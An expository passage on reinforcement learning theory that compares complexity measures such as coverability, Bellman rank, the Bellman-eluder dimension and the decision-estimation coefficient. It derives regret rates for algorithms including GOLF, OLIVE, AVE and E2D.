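Xie and colleagues give an example with $n$ hypotheses in which $C$ is at most 6 and the Bellman-eluder dimension is at least $n-1$. A simplified version shows how this comes about. The robot sees $n$ freshly tossed coins and then goes through one of two doors. Room 1 pays 0.4 and room 2 pays 0.6. The coins stay visible but influence nothing. (An idle first step keeps the starting state fixed.)

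Besides $Q^*$, the class contains a hypothesis $f^i$ for each coin $i$. When coin $i$ shows tails, $f^i$ predicts the true rewards. When it shows heads, $f^i$ predicts 1 in room 1 and 0 in room 2. Its predictions at the doors match those in the rooms, so the class is complete. Its greedy policy $\pi_i$ goes to room 1 on heads and room 2 on tails. $f^i$ predicts an average reward of 0.8 for $\pi_i$, but the true average is 0.5. The optimal policy averages 0.6.

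Choosing a door at random covers every policy to within a factor of 2, so $C\le2$ for any number of coins. Under its own policy, $f^i$ predicts 0.6 too much in the room whenever coin $i$ shows heads, which makes its average Bellman error there 0.3. Under another policy $\pi_j$, the choice of room depends on coin $j$. When coin $i$ shows heads, the robot is equally likely to be in room 1, where $f^i$ predicts 0.6 too much, and in room 2, where it predicts 0.6 too little, and the average error is zero. The table of errors is 0.3 times the identity matrix, so the Bellman-eluder dimension is at least $n$. Measuring errors at single states instead does not help, because for each coin there is a state in which only that coin shows heads and only its hypothesis is wrong.

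OLIVE must try the wrong hypotheses one by one, because they all predict more than 0.6 and each shows zero average error until the robot follows its policy. But the squared error of $f^i$ averages 0.18 under every policy. One episode gives evidence against about half the hypotheses, those whose coins show heads. With 1,000 coins and noiseless rewards, ten episodes leave about one wrong hypothesis on average, while OLIVE needs up to 1,000 batches.

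Putting squared errors into the definition of the Bellman-eluder dimension does not fully close the gap, because the definition records only whether an error exceeds the threshold and ignores by how much. Xie and colleagues compare two problems over a million episodes, here with a threshold of 0.01:

| | Bandit | Rare state |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 100 actions, one of which pays off 1% more often | the learner reaches a special state in 1% of episodes, where one of 100 actions pays 1 |
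| Squared Bellman-eluder dimension | about 100 | about 100 |
| Unavoidable or typical regret | about 10,000 | below 100 |

Telling two actions apart in the bandit takes about 10,000 noisy trials of each, while a single try in the rare state shows whether an action is right. To cover both effects, Xie and colleagues define the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which adds up the squared new error divided by the larger of 1 and the accumulated squared error on past policies. The coefficient is small whenever coverability or the Bellman-eluder dimension is small, and GOLF's regret scales with its square root.

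Not every offline coverage condition carries over to online learning. Some offline algorithms need data that cover only the optimal policy, but assuming that such data exist does not restrict the online problem, because the optimal policy covers itself in every environment. Xie and colleagues also use the tree with one good path to rule out a condition that covers only the Bellman residuals of the class, on average over the steps. Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023) study further conditions from offline learning in *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage*. In *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy turn a quantity related to coverability into an objective that a learner can maximise to explore.

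### Reward only at the end of an episode

All the tests so far compare a prediction with the reward at a single step. But often the learner gets only one score for the whole episode, as when people rate a language model's complete answer or a clinical trial records the outcome of a course of treatment. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that low coverability is still enough for sample-efficient learning in this setting.

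Their learner has a class of reward functions as well as a class of value functions. It chooses one function from each class jointly, maximising the predicted value minus two penalties: GOLF's loss with guessed rewards in place of observed ones, and the squared difference between the total guessed reward and the score. To collect data, the learner follows the chosen policy for the first $h$ steps and a fixed reference policy afterwards, once for every $h$. With realizable classes and a helper class that is complete for every candidate reward function, this takes on the order of $CH^3\log N/\epsilon^2$ episodes, only a factor of $H$ more than GOLF needs with a reward at every step. Fitting the reward function first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because the learner may settle on a policy whose data never correct the reward model.

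Completeness is unnecessary if transitions are deterministic. The next state then adds no variance to the target, and the rewards along an episode sum to exactly $\sum_h\big(Q^*_h(s_h,a_h)-V^*_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\big)$. The learner can compute this sum from a candidate value function and compare it directly with the score.

Conditions on the form of the functions are less robust than coverability when the learner sees only the total reward of each episode. Chen and colleagues construct two-step problems with known transitions and generalised linear rewards in $d$ dimensions. About $d^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes suffice if the learner sees the reward at each step, but if it sees only the total, the problem is as hard as finding the hidden cap of a ReLU neuron and takes exponentially many episodes in $d$. Coverability does not depend on the reward function, so the positive result for coverability still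 holds when only the total is observed.

The same algorithm can learn from preferences, where the learner sees only which of two episodes a judge prefers. Chen and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring an episode is a logistic function of the difference in total reward, and they replace the squared penalty on the score with a logistic loss. The algorithm pairs each episode of the new policy with one from a reference policy. It is optimistic about the new policy's predicted advantage over the reference policy, because preferences don't reveal absolute reward levels. The number of episodes has the same order as before, with a constant that depends on how sharply the preference probability changes with the difference in reward.

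## Regret rates under each condition

OLIVE and BiLin-UCB have PAC guarantees, which explore-then-commit converts into regret of order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ episodes. GOLF has regret of order $\sqrt T$ but requires completeness. Over a million episodes, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000 respectively, ignoring other factors.

Regret depends partly on the estimation policy. With on-policy estimation, the learner tests hypotheses while following its current policy, so an episode loses no more reward than that policy does. Off-policy estimation requires actions that the current policy would not take, and a single such action can lose most of an episode's reward, however good the policy is.

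The other is whether one episode is enough to estimate a hypothesis's loss. In the two-step example, the discrepancy of $Q^*$ for going right is 0.3 or $-0.3$, so its square is 0.09 in every episode even though its average is zero. To estimate the square of the average, the learner needs at least two episodes under the same policy. The product of the two discrepancies is 0.09 or $-0.09$ with equal probability, which correctly averages to zero. Algorithms that test average errors therefore collect episodes in batches and cannot improve the policy until a batch is complete. GOLF needs no batches, because under completeness it can subtract the variance from the squared loss.

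### $\sqrt T$ regret under low Bellman rank

Dong and colleagues showed that neither obstacle rules out $\sqrt T$ regret for V-type Bellman rank. Their algorithm, AVE (Adaptive Value-function Elimination), changes OLIVE in two ways.

OLIVE uses batches large enough for the final accuracy from the start, even when testing a very poor policy. AVE tests each policy at accuracies $\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac18$ and so on, and stops as soon as it detects an error. If the largest Bellman error of an optimistic hypothesis is about $\epsilon$, its policy loses at most about $H\epsilon$ per episode. Detecting the error takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes, so the total loss is about $H/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. The ellipsoid argument for OLIVE then applies to each accuracy level separately. The learner may have to return to the same direction at a finer accuracy, but there are only about $\log_2(H/\epsilon)$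 levels.

The random action in OLIVE's elimination step is harder to replace. A batch of $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes with a uniformly random action can lose a constant amount in each episode, which again gives the $T^{2/3}$ regret of explore-then-commit. Dong and colleagues observed that choosing the action at the last step is a contextual bandit problem, where the state is the context and each hypothesis is an expert that recommends an action. AVE drops the hypotheses whose recommended actions earn clearly less than those of the roll-in hypothesis. It then draws actions from a distribution over the remaining hypotheses, chosen so that each one's recommended action is taken often enough to test it. The average importance weight stays of order $A$, as with uniformly random actions, but AVE takes a uniformly random action in only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the episodes.

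At earlier steps, an action also affects later rewards. AVE replaces those rewards with each hypothesis's own prediction for the next state, then checks whether the predictions are right on average. If they are, drawing actions from the remaining hypotheses loses little reward. Otherwise, one of these hypotheses must have a large Bellman error at a later step under its own policy. AVE finds that hypothesis by repeatedly halving the set, then runs the elimination at that later step instead. Each switch is to a later step, so the switching ends by the last step.

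AVE may discard a hypothesis with no Bellman error because its actions are poor. AVE keeps $Q^*$ because it has no Bellman error and its actions are optimal after any roll-in.

The theorem assumes realizability, V-type Bellman rank $d$, finitely many actions and a fixed starting state. It also assumes that $F$ is closed under concatenation, meaning that a function which follows one member of $F$ up to some step and another member afterwards also belongs to $F$. This holds whenever the learner uses a separate function for each step. Completeness is not among the assumptions. The regret is of order

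$$\frac{d^2H^4A\log^3|F|}{\epsilon}+\epsilon T,\qquad\text{which the best }\epsilon\text{ turns into}\qquad dH^2\sqrt{A\,T\log^3|F|},$$

up to further logarithms.

The factors other than $T$ in AVE's bound are large. For $d=5$, $H=10$, $A=4$ and a million hypotheses, the bound is about $51{,}000\sqrt T$, which is below the trivial bound of $T$ only after about 2.6 billion episodes. Explore-then-commit with OLIVE has a bound of about $240\,T^{2/3}$ on the same problem. If we ignore constants in both bounds, AVE's is smaller only after about $10^{14}$ episodes.

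The slower rates below hold for broader conditions, so they do not contradict this theorem. AVE relies on the V-type test working with any distribution over actions that includes the tested hypothesis's action often enough. A general bilinear class may require a particular estimation policy, which the learner cannot replace with nearly optimal actions. Foster, Kakade and colleagues wrote in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) that they knew of no algorithm with $\sqrt T$ regret for general bilinear classes. Estimation under Q-type Bellman rank needs no random actions, so AVE's gradual increase in accuracy should be enough for $\sqrt T$ regret without assuming completeness, although Dong and colleagues' theorem covers only the V-type.

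### The decision-estimation coefficient

Foster and colleagues' paper introduced a more general way to find regret rates, the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC). Suppose the learner has a guess $\bar m$ for the true model. It picks a distribution $p$ over policies, and an opponent then picks the true model $m$ from the class $M$. The DEC is the value of this game:

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(M,\bar m)=\min_{p}\ \max_{m\in M}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\Big[V_m-V_m^{\pi}-\gamma\,D_{\mathrm H}^2\big(m(\pi),\bar m(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

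Here $V_m$ is the optimal value in model $m$, $V_m^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in $m$, and $m(\pi)$ is the distribution of everything the learner observes in an episode. The squared Hellinger distance $D_{\mathrm H}^2(P,P')=\sum_z(\sqrt{P(z)}-\sqrt{P'(z)})^2$ measures how easy it is to distinguish the two models from one episode. The opponent maximizes the learner's lost reward minus $\gamma$ times this distance, which measures the evidence against the guess. If the DEC is small, the learner can choose policies that either lose little reward or produce evidence that the guess is wrong. The notation $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(M)$ denotes the largest DEC over all guesses.

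A bandit with $A$ actions shows how the DEC depends on $\gamma$. Suppose that under the guess, every action pays 1 with probability $\tfrac12$, and that the opponent can raise this probability by $\Delta$ for one action. By symmetry, the learner should pick its action uniformly. It then loses $(1-1/A)\Delta$ on average, and the expected squared Hellinger distance is about $\Delta^2/A$. The opponent does best with $\Delta=(A-1)/2\gamma$, and the value is

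$$\frac{(A-1)^2}{4A\gamma}\approx\frac{A}{4\gamma}.$$

With 10 actions and $\gamma=100$, the worst $\Delta$ is 0.045 and the value is about 0.02. A smaller $\Delta$ would cause less regret, and a larger one would be too easy to detect.

In the tree with one good path, each of the $A^H$ paths acts as an arm, and the good path has a fixed advantage $\epsilon$. The value is about $\epsilon-\gamma\epsilon^2/A^H$, which stays close to $\epsilon$ until $\gamma$ is of order $A^H/\epsilon$.

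Foster and colleagues turn the definition into an algorithm called Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D). Before each episode, the learner fits a model $\hat m_t$ to the past data, uses it as the guess, and draws a policy from the distribution that solves the game. The true model $m^*$ is one of the opponent's options, so the expected loss in the episode is at most

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(M,\hat m_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm H}^2(m^*(\pi_t),\hat m_t(\pi_t))\big].$$

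Adding this up over $T$ episodes gives

$$\text{Regret}(T)\le T\cdot\mathrm{dec}_\gamma+\gamma\cdot\mathrm{Est},$$

where Est is the total estimation error. For a finite class, Est is of order $\log|M|$. In the bandit example, balancing the two terms gives regret of order $\sqrt{AT\log|M|}$.

The DEC also yields a lower bound. If the guess happens to be true, a learner with low regret on it can gather only limited evidence, which may not be enough to rule out the alternative under which its policies lose the most. Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order

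$$\max_\gamma\ \min\big\{T\cdot\mathrm{dec}^{\mathrm{loc}}_\gamma(M),\ \gamma\big\}$$

on some model in the class, up to logarithms. The label "loc" means that the opponent may use only models whose optimal value exceeds that of the guess by at most about $\gamma/T$. For the bandit this gives $\sqrt{AT}$, and for the tree it gives the exponential lower bound. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* stresses this double role: the same quantity limits what any algorithm can achieve and determines how much E2D explores.

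### The gap of $\log|M|$

Unlike the 2021 upper bound, the lower bound restricts the opponent to nearby models, considers only guesses inside the class, and lacks the factor $\log|M|$. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) removes the first two differences by changing the game. Its constrained DEC drops the opponent's penalty for evidence and instead allows only models whose expected squared Hellinger distance from the guess is below a cap. The guess may also be a mixture of models in $M$, even if the mixture is not in $M$.

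Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible regret then lies between $T$ times the constrained DEC with a cap of about $1/T$ and $T$ times the constrained DEC with a cap of about $\log|M|/T$. When the constrained DEC grows as the square root of the cap, as it does for bandits, the two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{\log|M|}$.

Either bound can be closer to the optimal regret, depending on the problem. In a linear bandit with $d$ features, the DEC's lower bound is $\sqrt{dT}$, but the optimal regret is of order $d\sqrt T$. The missing factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from the difficulty of estimation, and the upper bound includes it because the logarithm of the class's covering number is of order $d$. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) explains that the lower bound lacks this factor because its proof compares the guess with one alternative at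 a time, which doesn't account for the difficulty of finding the true model among many.

For other problems the upper bound is too high. In an earlier example, irrelevant background pixels added about 6,900 to $\log|M|$, which raises E2D's bound by a factor of up to 83. These pixels should not raise the bound for a learner that estimates only value functions.

### The cost of exploration in a bilinear class

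For a bilinear class of dimension $d$ with bounded discrepancies, Foster and colleagues use posterior sampling to prove that the DEC is at most of order $H^2d/\gamma$ with on-policy estimation and $\sqrt{H^3d/\gamma}$ with off-policy estimation.

The square root comes from forced exploration. At each step, the learner replaces its own action by one from the estimation policy with probability $\alpha/H$, which costs at most $\alpha$ per episode. Only a fraction of the episodes now contains useful evidence, so the term $d/\gamma$ grows to $d/(\alpha\gamma)$. Ignoring powers of $H$, the total is

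$$\alpha+\frac{d}{\alpha\gamma},$$

which is smallest at $\alpha=\sqrt{d/\gamma}$ and then equals $2\sqrt{d/\gamma}$.

With E2D, these bounds give regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log|M|}$ on-policy and $(d\log|M|)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ off-policy, times powers of $H$. The on-policy rate is $\sqrt T$ without completeness, but the learner needs a realizable class of models, and the regret bound grows with the size of that class.

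### From models to value functions

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2022) replaced $\log|M|$ by $\log|F|$ with an optimistic version of the DEC. The learner keeps a distribution $\rho$ over hypotheses in $F$ instead of a single guessed model, and the game becomes

$$\max_\rho\ \min_p\ \max_{m\in M}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p,\ f\sim\rho}\big[V_f-V_m^\pi-\gamma\,D^\pi(f,m)\big].$$

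The term $D^\pi(f,m)$ measures how badly $f$ fits the data that policy $\pi$ produces in model $m$. It is the squared average discrepancy, averaged over the steps, but can be the average squared Bellman error when completeness holds. The predicted value $V_f$ replaces the optimal value $V_m$, so the game bounds the regret only if the hypotheses drawn from $\rho$ predict at least the optimal value on average. To ensure this, the estimation procedure has to favour hypotheses with high predicted values.

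Liu, Wei and Zimmert remove the optimism in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*. Their coefficient is called Dig-DEC, for "dual information gain". The opponent now picks a distribution $\nu$ over models, and the quantity inside the expectation is

$$V_m-V_m^\pi-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\nu_F(\cdot\mid\pi,o)\,\big\|\,\rho\big)-\gamma\,D^\pi(f,m).$$

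Here $o$ is the observed episode, $\nu_F(\cdot\mid\pi,o)$ is the distribution over hypotheses that Bayes' rule gives after that episode, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. On average, the KL term splits into two parts. One penalises the opponent for choosing a $\nu$ far from the learner's beliefs $\rho$, which makes optimism unnecessary. The other is the information that the episode provides about the hypothesis.

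The information term can detect differences that an average discrepancy misses. If an action always gives a reward of 0.5 in one model and gives 0 or 1 with equal probability in another, the mean rewards agree, but a single observed reward distinguishes the models. Liu, Wei and Zimmert construct a three-armed bandit on which the 2022 algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T$ and theirs has regret of at most 1. They also prove that Dig-DEC is at most $1/\gamma$ larger than the optimistic DEC, so it covers every problem that the older coefficient does.

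### Deriving the four exponents

The regret is again at most $T$ times the coefficient, plus $\gamma\cdot\mathrm{Est}$. As before, the coefficient shrinks as $1/\gamma$ on-policy and as $1/\sqrt\gamma$ off-policy. $\mathrm{Est}$ depends on whether the learner needs batches.

Without completeness, the learner follows one policy for a batch of $\tau$ episodes and splits the batch in half. For each hypothesis, it averages the discrepancy over each half and multiplies the two averages. As in the example with $Q^*$, the product is an unbiased estimate of the squared expected discrepancy. Est includes a term of about $\tau$ from the delay in learning and a term of about $T/\tau^2$ from noise in the estimates. Their sum is smallest when $\tau$ is about $T^{1/3}$, where it is also of order $T^{1/3}$.

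The 2022 algorithm squares the average over the whole batch. Even for $Q^*$, this square is about $1/\tau$ instead of zero, and the bias adds up to about $T/\tau$ over all episodes. The best batch size is then $\sqrt T$, and Est is of order $\sqrt T$. For a million episodes, the new method uses batches of about 100 episodes, while the 2022 algorithm uses batches of about 1,000.

With completeness, the learner can update after every episode. For each hypothesis $f$, it keeps a second set of weights over functions that might equal the Bellman target of $f$. The loss of $f$ is its own squared error minus the weighted average error of these functions, which serve the same purpose as GOLF's helper class. The second set of weights takes time to learn, which could add a lot of error if many hypotheses gained weight one after another. Liu, Wei and Zimmert therefore add a penalty whenever a hypothesis's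 weight reaches a new high. The penalties on the true hypothesis add up to only about $\log^2|F|$ over the run, so Est does not grow with $T$. The 2022 procedure had an error of order $T^{1/3}$ in this setting.

Write the coefficient as $\gamma^{-a}$ and Est as $T^b$, ignoring all other factors. The two terms $T\gamma^{-a}$ and $\gamma T^b$ are equal when $\gamma^{1+a}=T^{1-b}$, which gives

$$\text{Regret}(T)\approx T^{(1+ab)/(1+a)}.$$

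| Estimation | Completeness | $a$ | $b$ | Regret, with the other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | no | $1$ | $1/3$ | $H\sqrt{d\log\lvert F\rvert}\;T^{2/3}$ |
| Off-policy | no | $1/2$ | $1/3$ | $H(dA^2\log\lvert F\rvert)^{1/3}\,T^{7/9}$ |
| On-policy | yes | $1$ | $0$ | $H\log\lvert F\rvert\sqrt{dT}$ |
| Off-policy | yes | $1/2$ | $0$ | $H(dA^2\log^2\lvert F\rvert)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ |

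Setting $b=\tfrac12$ in the formula gives the 2022 algorithm's regret rates without completeness: $T^{3/4}$ on-policy and $T^{5/6}$ off-policy. With completeness, the algorithm had $b=\tfrac13$ and an on-policy rate of $T^{2/3}$.

These rates improve on those of earlier DEC methods but not on those of optimistic algorithms. Without completeness, explore-then-commit with BiLin-UCB already had regret of order $T^{2/3}$, both on-policy and off-policy, which is better than $T^{7/9}$. With completeness and on-policy estimation, the new rate matches GOLF's, although the bound is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log|F|}$. The slower rates are upper bounds for particular methods, and Liu, Wei and Zimmert leave open the limits of model-free learning.

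*Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* (2025) had already reached $\sqrt T$ for linear $Q^*/V^*$ without completeness, where the best earlier rate was $T^{2/3}$. Its algorithm uses only the KL term and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after every episode. The estimation error is then a sum of terms $\log\big(\rho_{t+1}(Q^*)/\rho_t(Q^*)\big)$. The intermediate beliefs cancel, and since the final belief is at most 1 and the first is $1/|F|$, the sum is at most $\log|F|$. This gives $b=0$ without batches. The difficulty is bounding the coefficient without the discrepancy term, and the method does not cover general bilinear classes, the Bellman-eluder dimension or coverability.

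### Rewards that change from episode to episode

Removing optimism helps most when an adversary chooses the rewards. In a hybrid MDP, the transition probabilities are fixed, but an adversary may choose a new reward function for each episode after seeing the previous ones. Regret compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight. If the transitions could change too, regret would depend on the DEC of all mixtures of models, which for MDPs is often too large to give a useful bound.

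A hybrid MDP has no fixed $Q^*$ to learn, so a hypothesis has to predict a policy's values under every possible reward function. Liu, Wei and Zimmert make this manageable by assuming that every reward function is linear in $d$ known features. A hypothesis then needs to predict only how much of each feature the policy will collect. The learner can test these predictions without the adversary's reward function, because it observes the features and can treat each one in turn as the reward.

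An optimistic learner would still need the reward function to compare predicted values, and if it sees only the rewards it collects, it has to estimate the rest. The game behind Dig-DEC contains no predicted values, so it avoids this problem. The coefficient shrinks more slowly than with fixed rewards, with $a=\tfrac13$ on-policy and $a=\tfrac14$ off-policy, while $b$ is unchanged. Without completeness, the formula gives $T^{5/6}$ on-policy and $T^{13/15}$ off-policy. With completeness, these rates improve to $T^{3/4}$ and $T^{4/5}$. Under coverability and completeness the rate is also $T^{3/4}$.

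An earlier paper by the same authors gives faster rates when the learner has a class of transition models, with regret of order $\sqrt T$ on-policy and $T^{2/3}$ off-policy. These bounds hold for arbitrary reward functions but grow with the logarithm of the number of models. That paper's model-free algorithm needed to see the whole reward function after each episode, and its regret was of order $T^{3/4}$ on-policy and $T^{5/6}$ off-policy. The new algorithm works without this information but has slower rates. For low-rank MDPs with unknown reward features, the new algorithm's bound grows polynomially with the number of candidate feature maps, while the bound for a specialised two-phase algorithm grows only logarithmically.

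### Logarithmic regret when the best action is clearly better

All the rates so far allow for the worst case, in which some action is almost as good as the best one and telling them apart takes most of the $T$ episodes. Suppose instead that every suboptimal action is worse by at least $\Delta$:

$$V^*_h(s)-Q^*_h(s,a)\ \ge\ \Delta\quad\text{whenever the left side is positive.}$$

In a bandit with two actions whose mean rewards differ by $\Delta$, it takes about $\log T/\Delta^2$ tries to be sure which is better. Each try of the worse action adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the total regret is about $\log T/\Delta$.

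For linear MDPs with rewards of up to 1 per step, earlier work had reached regret of order $d^3H^5/\Delta$, up to logarithmic factors that include powers of $\log T$. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, analyse LSVI-UCB++, an optimistic algorithm whose worst-case regret of $d\sqrt{H^3T}$ is nearly optimal. It fits values by linear regression, gives noisy transitions less weight, and adds a bonus for state-action pairs whose features point in little-explored directions. They prove a bound of order

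$$\frac{d^2H^3}{\Delta}+d^6H^5.$$

The second term can be much larger than the first. For $d=5$, $H=10$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the first term is 250,000 and the second is about 1.6 billion, while the older bound is 125 million. The new bound is smaller than the older one for linear MDPs only when $\Delta$ is below about $1/d^3$, which is 0.008 for $d=5$.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has expected regret of at least order $dH^3\log T/\Delta$ on some linear MDP, so the factors $\log T$ and $H^3$ are unavoidable. They prove a lower bound of order $d^2H^3/\Delta$ for a class of optimistic algorithms, including LSVI-UCB++, whose exploration bonuses stay active throughout learning. Removing the remaining factor of $d$ would therefore require a different kind of exploration, unless a stronger general lower bound shows that the factor is unavoidable.

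Some earlier results bound the regret by a constant independent of $T$. These bounds hold with probability $1-\delta$, whereas the lower bound is on expected regret, which also includes the rare runs where the constant bound fails.

A positive $\Delta$ is a strong assumption in a large state space, because $\Delta$ is the smallest gap over all states. In many problems with continuous states, $Q^*$ varies continuously with the state, so the gap shrinks to zero near the boundary between regions where different actions are best.

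### The rates side by side

The table omits logarithms and all factors other than $T$ and $\Delta$. "Realizable values" means that the class contains $Q^*$. "Realizable models" means that the class contains the true model, in which case the bound also depends on the size of the model class.

| Condition | Assumptions | Regret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-type Bellman rank | realizable values, closure under concatenation | $\sqrt T$ | Dong and colleagues |
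| Q-type Bellman-eluder dimension | completeness | $\sqrt T$ | Jin and colleagues |
| V-type Bellman-eluder dimension | completeness | $T^{2/3}$ | Liu, Wei and Zimmert |
| Coverability | completeness | $\sqrt T$ | Xie and colleagues |
| Q-type witness rank | realizable models | $\sqrt T$ | Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues |
| Bilinear class, on-policy | realizable models | $\sqrt T$ | Foster and colleagues |
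| Bilinear class, off-policy | realizable models | $T^{2/3}$ | Foster and colleagues |
| Bilinear class, on-policy or off-policy | realizable values | $T^{2/3}$ | Du and colleagues, with explore-then-commit |
| Bilinear class, on-policy | completeness, restricted choice of discrepancy function | $\sqrt T$ | Liu, Wei and Zimmert |
| Linear $Q^*/V^*$ | realizable values | $\sqrt T$ | *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* |
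| Bilinear class, on-policy, adversarial rewards | realizable values, rewards linear in known features | $T^{5/6}$, or $T^{3/4}$ with completeness | Liu, Wei and Zimmert |
| Bilinear class, off-policy, adversarial rewards | realizable values, rewards linear in known features | $T^{13/15}$, or $T^{4/5}$ with completeness | Liu, Wei and Zimmert |
| Linear MDP | smallest gap $\Delta>0$ | $1/\Delta$ times powers of $\log T$ | Zhang and colleagues |

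## Which conditions contain which

A learning problem can satisfy several of these conditions at once, and each condition has its own algorithm and bound, so we need to know which conditions imply others to know which guarantees apply. One condition implies another if, in every environment and for every hypothesis class, the second parameter is small whenever the first is, up to polynomial and logarithmic factors. The definition requires small values, not just finite ones, because all these parameters are finite when the hypothesis class is finite.

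### Completeness and coverability stand apart from the ranks

Low rank does not imply Bellman completeness. The earlier two-step environment has three states, so every rank is at most 3, but the class containing only $Q^*$ and the wrong hypothesis $f$ is not complete. OLIVE can learn with that class, but GOLF has no guarantee for it. Du and colleagues give larger examples of low rank without completeness, namely low occupancy complexity, linear mixture MDPs and many other model-based problems.

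Completeness does not imply low rank either. In the tree with one good path, the Bellman operator maps the next-step values of a hypothesis $f_p$ to the values $f_p$ already has one step earlier. At the last step, it produces the true reward function, which is $Q^*$ there. The class is therefore complete, yet every algorithm needs exponentially many episodes. Every parameter with a polynomial guarantee, including both Bellman ranks and the Bellman-eluder dimension, must therefore be exponentially large for this tree. Du and colleagues list "Bellman complete" among the frameworks for efficient learning, but they mean linear Bellman completeness, where the functions are also linear in $d$ known features. The linearity bounds the Q-type rank by $d$.

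Low Bellman rank, low witness rank and linear Bellman completeness do not guarantee small coverability, as a simple example shows. A robot chooses between two buttons at each of $H$ steps, and the average reward depends only on the step and the button. The state is a record of every button pressed so far. A hypothesis is a list of $2H$ average rewards. Its Bellman error at step $h$ is its error in the average reward of one button at that step, so the Q-type rank is at most 2 and the V-type rank is 1. The class is linear Bellman complete, with one feature per button, and the witness rank is also 1 if the hypotheses are models. But every sequence of buttons is the greedy policy of some hypothesis and leads to a different state. No single distribution covers all these states well, and the coverability is $2^H$, which is over a million for $H=20$.

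In the other direction, the example with $n$ coins and two doors showed that low coverability does not imply a low Bellman-eluder dimension.

### Two routes to a low Bellman-eluder dimension

Jin and colleagues prove that low Bellman rank implies low Bellman-eluder dimension, with the same novelty argument that later served for BiLin-UCB. Suppose that at some step, $m$ roll-in policies form an independent sequence at tolerance $\epsilon$. For the $t$-th policy, let $x_t$ be its vector $X_h$, and let $w_t$ be the vector $W_h$ of the hypothesis that witnesses its independence. Then

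$$\sum_{i<t}\langle x_i,w_t\rangle^2\le\epsilon^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad|\langle x_t,w_t\rangle|>\epsilon.$$

We can rescale the vectors so that none is longer than $\sqrt\zeta$. Let $\Sigma_t=\frac{\epsilon^2}{\zeta}I+\sum_{i<t}x_ix_i^\top$. The first inequality gives $w_t^\top\Sigma_tw_t\le2\epsilon^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second is then possible only if the novelty $x_t^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}x_t$ exceeds $\tfrac12$, so each policy in the sequence multiplies the determinant of $\Sigma$ by more than $\tfrac32$. The vectors have bounded length, which limits the determinant, and comparing the two gives

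$$\Big(\frac32\Big)^m\le\Big(1+\frac{\zeta^2m}{d\,\epsilon^2}\Big)^d.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $m$ and the right side grows polynomially, so $m$ is at most of order $1+d\log(1+\zeta/\epsilon)$. For $d=5$, $\zeta=2\sqrt5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the inequality allows sequences of up to 134 policies. The proof works for either type, as long as the rank and the dimension are of the same type.

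The second route assumes that the class is complete. As noted earlier, every Bellman residual is then a difference between two functions in the class, so the Bellman-eluder dimension for single state-action pairs is at most the eluder dimension of the class. Without completeness, $\mathcal{B}_hf_{h+1}$ could be far more complicated than any function in the class.

Some problems have low Bellman-eluder dimension although neither route applies. Jin and colleagues give a family of one-step problems with $m$ actions, all of which pay nothing. Scaled to our range of rewards, the hypothesis $f^i$ predicts 1 for action $i$ and 0.5 for every other action. (The family as they define it leaves out $Q^*=0$, but adding it changes none of the counts below, because it has no error.) For $m=4$, the table of errors is

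$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.5&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0.5&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In general it has rank $m$. The eluder dimension is at least $m-1$ because it is based on differences between hypotheses, and $f^1$ and $f^2$ agree on every action except the first two, so they cannot be distinguished by their values on other actions. The Bellman-eluder dimension is based instead on differences between a hypothesis and the truth. Every wrong hypothesis errs by at least 0.5 on every action, so a learner can refute all of them with one trial. If a sequence has $k$ independent actions, the witness for the last one has squared errors totaling at least $(k-1)/4$ on the others. This total can be at most $\epsilon'^2$, where $\epsilon'$ is the tolerance, and no error exceeds 1, so $k$ is at most 5 for any $m$.

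The V-type rank in this family is 1 because nothing happens before the tested action. If the robot instead chooses one of $m$ doors and collects the reward in the room behind it, the V-type rank is also $m$.

A more natural example is the kernel reactive POMDP. It can have infinitely many hidden states, and their transition probabilities are inner products of infinite-dimensional vectors with low information gain. The candidate functions can be any functions of the current observation, so their eluder dimension can be arbitrarily large. The Bellman rank can also be infinite. Jin and colleagues show that the V-type Bellman-eluder dimension is still at most the effective dimension of the vectors, which is essentially the critical information gain.

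### Problems that separate the Q-type from the V-type

Suppose after an idle first step the robot sees $n$ freshly tossed coins and presses a button marked "heads" or one marked "tails". Either button gives a reward of 0.5. Besides $Q^*$, the class contains a hypothesis $f^i$ for each coin $i$. This hypothesis predicts 0.8 for the button that matches coin $i$ and 0.2 for the other.

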